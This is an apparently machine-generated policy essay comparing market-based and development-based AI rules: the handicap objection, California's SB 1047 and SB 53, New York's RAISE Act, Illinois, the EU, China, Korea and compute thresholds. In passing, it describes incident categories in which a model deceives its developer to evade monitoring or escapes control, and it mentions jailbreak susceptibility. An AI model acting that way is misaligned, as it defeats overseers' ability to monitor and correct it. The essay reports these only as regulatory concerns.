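# Regulating AI models where they are offered rather than where they are developed

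## The claim that regulation helps foreign developers, and the market-based reply

A government can regulate AI developers through a development-based rule, which covers companies that train their models or keep their laboratories in its jurisdiction. It can instead use a market-based rule, which covers companies that offer a model to users there, wherever they built it.

If California required every AI laboratory in the state to hold a licence before training a large model, a laboratory in San Francisco would need one even if all its customers lived in Japan. A laboratory in Beijing would not need one even if half its customers lived in Los Angeles, and the San Francisco laboratory could avoid the requirement by moving to Nevada. If California instead required anyone offering a large model to its residents to test it for dangerous capabilities first, both laboratories would have to run the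 tests if they had Californian customers. Moving to Nevada would not exempt the San Francisco laboratory, which would have to stop serving Californians to avoid the tests.

The American debate about market-based rules has mostly concerned two California bills by Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers to test their most expensive models for the ability to cause critical harm and to add safeguards, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed a narrower successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office.

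Both bills use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. They set it at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and SB 1047 later added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. The number of operations gives a rough idea of a model's scale. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared it to the amount of steel in a vehicle, which distinguishes a truck from a sedan but gives little indication of what either can do.

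Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), the head of public policy at Stability AI, wrote that users had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 more than eight million times in a single month and that no company could "rescind digital files held by millions of people".

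### The handicap objection

Opponents of these bills, and of AI regulation more widely, often argue that domestic rules slow only domestic developers and so hand the lead to foreign ones, by which they nearly always mean Chinese ones. Call this the handicap objection. As a chain of premises it runs:

1. Safety rules cost developers time and money.
2. The rules bind only domestic developers.
3. Foreign rivals carry on unbound.
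4. So the lead passes abroad, and the risk remains, because the foreign models can do the same harm.

The argument also requires the delay from regulation to be large compared with the lead, but its proponents seldom give figures. David Sacks, an investor who served as the White House's "AI czar" and still advises President Trump, gave a figure for the lead but not the delay in June 2026. In an interview quoted in Fox Business's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. If his estimate is right, a rule that delays American developers once, by a month, removes between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. A rule that permanently slows them by a tenth sets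 them back 1.2 months a year, which would eliminate the lead in five to seven and a half years if Chinese developers kept up the old American pace. The argument therefore depends heavily on how burdensome the rule is, and an approval agency is much more burdensome than anything in Wiener's bills.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) gave the most detailed account of the costs in a letter to Wiener about SB 1047. It listed a safety protocol with detailed testing procedures, annual reviews, an outside auditor, and a statement of the model's risks that an officer would have to sign under penalty of perjury. Fines would start at 10% of the cost of the computing power and rise to 30% for later violations. The firm called this the worst time for new burdens, since Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models". It did not estimate how long the duties would delay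 a leading lab. Most of the costs it described fall hardest on startups without lawyers, so its complaint is at least as much about competition among American firms as about China.

OpenAI's August 2024 letter opposing the same bill, SB 1047, made a narrower argument than its reputation suggests. OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and endorsed the fear of Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". But the company asked for federal rules in place of state ones, and said that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. The objection that regulation handicaps American developers does not by itself favour federal rules over state ones, because a federal rule that bound only American laboratories would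 handicap them against Chinese ones just as a Californian rule would.

OpenAI's submission to the White House the following March contains the version of this claim that is hardest to answer. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed the "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states' AI laws as one of China's strategic advantages, because these laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". Even a law that covers Chinese developers on paper can constrain only American ones in practice, because they have offices, staff and bank accounts within a prosecutor's reach. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and asked for a federal scheme that would shield participating companies from state rules on frontier model security, giving SB 1047 as the example.

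The Trump administration turned the objection into policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also criticizes some state laws for reaching beyond state borders. This criticism fits poorly with the handicap objection, since the further a state law reaches, the fewer rivals it leaves unregulated. But the order is concerned with commerce between American states and does not discuss whether such laws reach Chinese firms.

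Some critics question the appeal to China. Sacks defended the administration's plan for a single federal rulebook as a way to stop China from racing ahead. The columnist Dave Lee replied that the White House treats China as a "useful bogeyman" until American technology companies want to sell there (*Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, 2025, written the week before the order appeared in print). The people making the argument also have interests, since a16z invests in AI developers and OpenAI would have had to comply, but none of this makes the argument wrong.

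Sacks's strongest evidence came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", Sacks wrote, if America bogs itself down. As Axios noted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), his post reads as an answer to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios also pointed out that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's open-weight release. The release is good evidence that American rules don't restrict foreign rivals, but much weaker evidence that regulation lets them catch up, because Moonshot closed the gap while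 the new federal scheme for sharing models before release was still voluntary.

### Wiener's reply

Y Combinator, the startup investor, had told Wiener that companies outside California would escape SB 1047 "as written", which would push innovation out of the state. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this false because the bill covered "any developer doing business in California, regardless of where they're located", and he compared it to the state's data privacy law. Six weeks later he made the same point to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that the bill's duties were "not triggered by a developer being located in California" and that it therefore did not put Californian companies at an unfair disadvantage.

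Wiener was answering a claim about firms leaving for other states, and neither letter mentions China. But his reasoning also applies to foreign developers, because a rule that does not depend on a laboratory's location treats one in Beijing the same as one in Austin.

This reply counters the handicap objection's premise that the rules bind only domestic developers, but not its premise that complying takes time and money. Wiener argued separately that the costs were small, because the bill required no licence and the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would do such testing. That argument would be just as strong if the bill had applied only to laboratories inside California.

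The reply also does not show that the bill would constrain foreign rivals. Wiener himself said that the bill does not cover a developer that does no business in California, which he called the fifth largest economy in the world. Giving up that market would be ruinous for an American laboratory, but it may be no sacrifice for a Chinese one that earns its money at home. The Chinese laboratory's model could still help someone attack California's power grid from abroad.

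a16z disputed even the premise that Wiener thought he had refuted. The text of the bill, a16z answered, nowhere required that a developer do business in California or deal with Californians. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so in the firm's view the bill would have bound only developers inside the state, and they could have escaped it by moving. That quarrel turns on statutory wording, and a legislature can settle it by writing the trigger into the text. Better drafting does nothing about Lehane's complaint, which concerns enforcement.

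### Rules on use and rules on development

a16z has its own answer to the problem, which is to regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. No single law governs how people build computers, Perault (2025) wrote in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, yet a person who commits a crime with a computer answers for the crime, and the law treats hammers the same way. Midha put it more bluntly, asking for "zero liability at the model layer". On this view a fraudster who uses a chatbot has committed fraud, and the company that trained the chatbot owes no special duties. The firm tied the proposal to the race with China in Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault's *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025), which warned of surrendering America's leadership if startups could not compete.

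Regulating "use, not development" differs from a market-based rule, although both direct attention away from the laboratory. The first proposal is about which conduct the law governs, while a market-based rule is about what connects a developer to the jurisdiction. A sale can trigger duties that reach far back into production. If a state bans the sale of meat from animals kept in cramped pens, farmers who want to sell there have to change how they keep their animals. SB 1047's duties also reached back into production. They included safety tests before release and cybersecurity protections, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*. a16z read the bill as also requiring developers to build in the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. The firm objected that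 such duties would bind developers "even if they never commercialize or sell" a model. A rule that applies even when nobody has offered the model to anyone goes beyond a purely market-based one.

The case for regulating training depends on the kind of harm at issue. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported remarks at a public meeting by Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors. Kagan said that building bioweapons and attacking infrastructure are already crimes, but the fact that "you've made that illegal" will not stop a terrorist organisation. Midha regarded such dangers as largely science fiction, and if he is right, there is little to gain from testing models before release. The two disagree about how likely catastrophic misuse is, and where developers are located has no bearing on that disagreement.

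The two proposals answer the handicap objection differently. Regulating use spares developers the cost but drops any duty to look for dangers in advance. A market-based rule keeps that duty and tries to impose it on foreign competitors too. The two camps have moved closer together than their slogans suggest. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts a national transparency standard that would require developers of base models to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers and what it is for. The roadmap would leave rules on development to Congress and let the states punish harmful uses.

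### What "the lead" refers to

People in this dispute use "the lead" to mean different things, often in the same document, and the market-based reply is stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

The market-based reply is strongest when companies compete for customers in the regulated market, which is California under a state law or the United States if Congress writes the rule. A Beijing laboratory competing to supply a Sacramento hospital would have to run the same tests as its San Francisco rival, and neither would gain an advantage by skipping them, provided that the state can make the Beijing laboratory comply.

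Sacks's estimate of six to nine months refers to a different lead, the gap in capability between the best American and Chinese models. Lehane meant the same gap when he wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". A laboratory can train a powerful model without any Californian customers, so a duty that depends on having such customers may never apply to it. The two kinds of lead are linked because a developer that gives up a rich market has less revenue to spend on its next model. How much that matters depends on how much it earned there.

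The lead can also mean where firms and talent are located. OpenAI had this in mind when it warned of engineers leaving, as did Midha when he predicted that startups would relocate to "more AI-friendly states or countries". Wiener wrote his reply to address this version of the claim. If the duty depends on where the customer is, a company gains nothing under the bill by moving its headquarters, although it might still move for other reasons or because its founders misread the law.

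Sales in the rest of the world belong with none of these, and they matter a good deal to the industry. Lehane wanted the United States to win "diffusion", with as many countries as possible building on American systems. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that the next phase of competition will depend partly on who supplies the best platform for building models. California's rules do not govern sales in Jakarta, but an American company that tests every model to satisfy California still bears the cost of those tests when it sells there. It may be competing against a Chinese company that has no Californian customers and does not have to run any tests.

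## What the laws say about who is covered

### SB 1047

On 11 August 2024 Wiener told Lofgren that SB 1047's duties depended on doing business in California, but the final version, which the Assembly passed seventeen days later, does not contain the phrase "doing business". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", and added companies that spend heavily on fine-tuning one (adjusting a trained model with further data). It did not require a developer to have customers, offices or computers in California. The state's privacy law, which Wiener had cited as the parallel, does include the words "does business in the State of California" in its definition of a covered business.

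The bill does refer to California in its definition of harm. It required developers to guard against "critical harms", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and it counted infrastructure as critical only if its loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". This condition tied one kind of harm to California but did not limit which developers were covered. Other critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, could happen anywhere.

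So a16z described the wording accurately. A court would have had to decide whether a16z was right that the bill would have bound only developers inside the state, but after Newsom's veto no court needed to.

Wiener's descriptions of the trigger also differed. Two weeks after the letter to Lofgren, Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that the bill would apply to businesses that offer their services to Californians, which is narrower than the letter's test of doing business in the state. For example, a Chinese conglomerate that sells televisions in Los Angeles but offers its chatbot only in China would meet the letter's test. It probably wouldn't meet the one reported in Fortune, because it doesn't offer Californians a model.

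Most of the bill's duties applied whether or not the developer had customers anywhere. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut down the model and any copies it controlled, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, publish a redacted version, and make senior staff responsible for following it. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use.

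A laboratory that kept its model in-house and used it to write its own software would therefore have had nearly all the same duties as a laboratory with millions of subscribers. The main exception was a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General, which a developer had to submit only while the model was in commercial or public use. a16z had complained that the duties would bind developers that never sold a model, and this was true of the final text.

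The bill could also have reached foreign developers through their computing suppliers. It covered anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about twelve days. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, determine whether it meant to train one, keep a record of its IP addresses, and be able to shut off the machines it was using. A Chinese laboratory that rented computers from an American cloud company would have had to identify itself, even if it never sold anything to a Californian. SB 53 has no such provision.

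### SB 53

An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety. But SB 53 identifies the companies it covers in the same way as SB 1047. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (*California SB 53*, 2025). The chapter on AI does not require that person to be in California, or to train, have users or do any business there. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, without specifying a location, so read literally, a company that releases a model only in Japan has deployed it.

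The act bases coverage on training, so it leaves out companies that only distribute a model. Suppose a hosting company in Los Angeles offers a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model to Californian hospitals. The hosting company has no duties under the act because it hasn't trained a model. Any duties fall on the laboratory in China.

Only one of the act's main duties begins with a release. Before or at the time of deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The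 act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

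The remaining duties apply to a developer because it has trained a frontier model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages the risks of using a model internally.
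- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, although the act's fines apply only to large ones. One kind of incident is a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That can happen long before release.
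- No frontier developer may silence or punish employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations.

SB 53 therefore combines the two approaches. The transparency report is typical of a market-based rule. The framework, the incident reports and the internal-use summaries look like parts of a development-based rule, but the law lacks the usual clause limiting such a rule to developers in the state. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office described the law as "commonsense guardrails on the development of frontier artificial intelligence models", which fits most of its duties.

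Whether SB 53 binds a company in Hangzhou depends on how courts fill the gap. They could read the act literally and apply it to every developer of a frontier model anywhere, even those that have never had a Californian user. That would invite the constitutional objections that state laws face when they reach beyond the state's borders. Courts could instead follow the presumption that a16z relied on and confine the act to developers working in California, in which case it would not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou or Nevada. Or they could apply the act to developers that make their models available to Californians, as Wiener described for SB 1047.

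The market-based reply depends on this last reading, which has little direct support in the text because a judge would have to add a link to California users that the legislature left out. It has some indirect support. Courts must construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and its findings mention protection of the public, which would be hard to achieve if a model in daily use in California fell outside the law because its developer was elsewhere. Commentators have been cautious. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) says only that California's law "may apply extraterritorially".

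The legislature could settle the matter with one sentence, and the act gives it a yearly opportunity to do so. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other factors, whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. The act does not list a connection to California as a factor.

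### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the scope clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* pointed out that California's SB 53 has no such clause and that the clause could help New York defend the act in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions and duties closely follow SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

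Under this clause, a developer can be covered either by working in New York or by offering its model there. A foreign developer will usually be covered, if at all, because it has users there. The words "in whole or in part" bring in a chatbot available across the United States, because it is deployed partly in New York. "Operating" is harder to interpret because the act does not define it. It might cover a model that runs on servers in Albany for customers elsewhere, or an AI agent that a company in Texas uses to do work on a New York bank's computers.

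RAISE's scope clause applies to models, whereas SB 53's definition applies to companies, so the two laws can treat unreleased models differently. Suppose a company in Texas sells one frontier model in New York and keeps a stronger one for its own researchers in Texas. Under SB 53, if the act reaches Texas at all, the company is a frontier developer and its framework must cover all its frontier models, including the stronger one. Under RAISE's wording, the stronger model is outside the law until someone develops, deploys or operates it in New York. If that model deceived its developer in Texas to get around monitoring, the company would apparently not have to tell New York.

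RAISE also requires a filing that SB 53 does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's main address, any New York offices, three contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so from 2027 anyone will be able to check whether a Chinese developer with users in New York has accepted that the law applies to it.

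Illinois copied the filing duty but not the scope clause. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting on 1 January 2027, the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" without a current disclosure statement. As in California, the act's other duties for developers (transparency reports, incident reports, frameworks and whistleblower rules) apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, regardless of activity in Illinois.

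A prosecutor could argue from this mismatch that the legislature knew how to write "in this State" and deliberately left it out of the other sections, so those sections apply more broadly. A developer could rely on the presumption a16z relies on and add that the filing section merely shows which companies the legislature had in mind.

The question of who is covered matters more in Illinois than in California, because Illinois requires more of developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, which Morrison Foerster notes that neither California nor New York requires. If this duty depends on activity in Illinois, laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou can both avoid it by keeping their models out of the state. If it depends on training alone, the San Francisco laboratory cannot avoid it, while the one in Hangzhou may ignore it.

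The three states' laws differ more in whom they cover than in the duties they impose, and the differences in coverage matter most for a company that is abroad or sells nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the laws "substantially harmonized" and together "a de facto national compliance standard". That is a fair description of the duties, and of what an American company that sells across the country faces.

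### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a purely market-based rule. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose AI models (roughly what SB 53 calls foundation models) on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, so a free chatbot or download can count.

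Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A laboratory that trains a model in Munich and never releases it has no obligations under the act, whereas the same laboratory in California would have to publish a framework and report incidents. Once a model is on the market, though, the European duties also cover how it was developed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must draw up technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

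The act also covers some companies that do not offer AI systems in the Union. Article 2 applies to providers and "deployers" outside the Union where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". (A deployer in the European act is an organisation that uses an AI system, whereas in SB 53 the term refers to releasing one.) Suppose a consultancy in Texas runs job applications through an AI system for a company in Lyon and sends back a ranking. Nobody has placed the system on the European market, but the act covers the consultancy because the company in Lyon uses the ranking. The clause refers to AI systems, the products that companies build from models, and does not mention general-purpose models, which come under the act when a provider places them on the European market.

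Read literally, the clause about output has no obvious limit, because a user in Ohio can email a generated paragraph to Berlin without the provider knowing. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) identified a difference in wording that might limit it. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article refers to output that "is used" there. The recital's wording would not cover the provider in the Ohio example, who did not intend the output to be used in Berlin. But that narrower wording carries less legal weight, because courts use recitals to interpret an article, not to override it.

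Models often reach Europe inside another company's product. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a developer as the model's provider if it supplies the model to a company outside the Union that builds it into a system and sells that system in the Union. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that built the system and chose to sell it in Europe becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Under SB 53, a Californian company that builds a product on a Chinese developer's model does not inherit the developer's duties, even if the developer stays out of reach.

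The guidelines do not bind courts, but the European Commission has said it will use them to guide its enforcement, which began for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

### China and South Korea

China's rules on generative AI also depend on where a service is offered. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures would therefore cover an American laboratory that opened its chatbot to users in Shanghai, but not a Hangzhou laboratory whose only customers were in California.

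South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4). An American or Chinese developer with Korean customers can therefore have duties under the act without having an office in Korea.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that three developers have each trained a model large enough, and earn revenue high enough, for every one of these laws.

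The first is a laboratory in San Francisco that releases nothing. It uses its model for its own research and has no staff, computers or customers outside California. The second is a firm in Hangzhou that trains in China and offers an app to the public in China and throughout the United States. The third is a firm in Paris that trains in France and sells access in the European Union, South Korea and every American state except California, whose users it blocks. It does no business in California.

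| Law | San Francisco laboratory | Hangzhou firm | Paris firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered, from before training | Covered on Wiener's description | Covered only on a literal reading |
| SB 53 | Covered, but owes no transparency report | Covered unless courts confine the act to developers in California | Covered only on a literal reading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
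| Illinois's SB 315 | Covered only on a literal reading | Must file; other duties depend on how courts read the act | Must file; other duties depend on how courts read the act |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Not covered, unless someone uses the app's output in the Union | Covered |
| China's Interim Measures | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

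The San Francisco laboratory must publish a framework, send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report incidents, although it sells nothing. If it moved its staff and computers to Reno, it would have no connection left with California, and SB 53 would cover it only on the most literal reading. Wiener's argument that a company gains nothing by moving therefore holds only for companies with Californian customers. For a laboratory without them, SB 53 is in effect the development-based rule described in the handicap objection.

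If the Hangzhou firm withdrew its app from the United States but kept training, it would, like the San Francisco laboratory, have a powerful model and no American users. The San Francisco laboratory would still have to give California a framework and reports, while the Hangzhou firm would have no obligations unless courts applied SB 53 worldwide. RAISE would likewise treat a laboratory in New York differently from one in Hangzhou, because it covers models developed in the state as well as models offered there.

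The European act avoids this difference. A laboratory that releases nothing has no duties under it, whether in Paris or Hangzhou. But the act achieves this equal treatment by imposing no duty to guard against what a model might do before it reaches the market, such as evading its developer's control. California's legislators chose to cover those dangers, and a state can do that reliably only for the laboratories within its borders. Equal treatment and coverage of those dangers conflict whenever a dangerous model has no customers, and better drafting can't reconcile them.

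If courts apply SB 53 to developers that make models available to Californians, the Paris firm's block on Californian users takes it outside the act, but none of the American laws specifies how well a block has to work. A student in Berkeley could get around it by connecting through a computer in Oregon. The company could then argue that it had not made the model available to a Californian, and the Attorney General could reply that the definition of "deploy" does not mention the developer's intentions. The block is also less useful to the firm than it may seem, because the firm must publish a nearly identical framework for New York anyway.

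## Which foreign developers the size thresholds catch

Most of these laws cover the hypothetical Hangzhou firm only because the example makes it large enough. SB 53 imposes duties only on developers that exceed a computation threshold, and its more demanding duties only on those that also exceed a revenue threshold. Neither threshold depends on nationality, but the developers most likely to exceed both are American, so the law may bind few foreign companies.

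### How the laws measure size

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material modification by the developer, according to the copy of the act in AGORA. If a laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so splitting the work into stages does not keep the model below the threshold.

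A foreign developer might escape the threshold by splitting the work between companies. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. If a firm in Shenzhen downloads an American open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the result is a frontier model, but apparently neither company is a frontier developer.

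The $500 million revenue test combines the gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. It counts revenue of every kind from every country.

| Law | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended) and Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
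| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, for the strictest duties | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, for the safety duties | None |
| China's Interim Measures | None | None |

The European threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower than California's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on benchmark results, the number of users and other signs of its capability or reach. Lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and summarizing the training data, apply even to much smaller general-purpose models. The act exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork, but not those that count as a systemic risk,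 so the threshold matters to Chinese laboratories that publish their weights.

### Where Chinese models fall

Developers seldom publish the number of operations used to train a model, but outsiders can often estimate it. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six come from running the model forwards to make a prediction, and four from working backwards to correct its parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts as active.

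DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, said that its V3 model of December 2024 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The same calculation gives similar results for two Chinese models of 2025, based on their developers' technical reports.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
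|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 4.8% |

These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 would count, but it added little computing for the models of that period. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for V3 itself.

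None of the three passes either threshold. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion parameters, must have taken more computation to train than the Qwen model in the table, but Alibaba did not publish the number of active parameters needed to calculate how much. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) reported that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models. It added that American government tests had found those models far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. By outside estimates, only a few models passed SB 53's threshold at that time, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

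That judgement about DeepSeek probably still holds in December 2026, though by a smaller margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has estimated that the computation used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year after 2020. If DeepSeek had kept that pace from V3, its largest run would have passed the European threshold around September 2025 and would pass California's around February 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a year after K2. At fivefold growth, it would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold but less than a sixth of California's. Reaching California's would have taken 34 times as much computation as K2.

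This is an extrapolation, and a single unusually large training run would invalidate it. But American export controls on advanced chips make very large runs harder for Chinese laboratories and give them a strong reason to find methods that need less computation. The controls therefore help keep Chinese developers below a threshold that American legislators set.

### Strong models below the line

Leaving these models out could matter, because a model trained with under 10^26 operations is no longer necessarily well behind the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms,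 although he called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The figure covers the same stages of training as SB 53's count. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs on the same forum, pointed out in a comment that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations. He also guessed that if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26, newer training methods from later in 2026 might produce an equally good model with a third as many. Another developer could then match Fable 5 while staying at or just below California's threshold.

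A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations covers a shrinking share of dangerous models as methods improve. It works especially poorly for foreign rivals, because a laboratory that follows the leaders can use methods the leaders have already found.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and outsiders know less about most Chinese laboratories than they do about Anthropic. If California's Attorney General claimed that a laboratory in Beijing had passed 10^26 operations, the state would need the laboratory's own records to prove it.

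SB 53 partly makes up for this by attaching its duties to companies. Its definition of a frontier developer sets no end date for that status, so a company that has started one training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the act, so it treats itself as covered.

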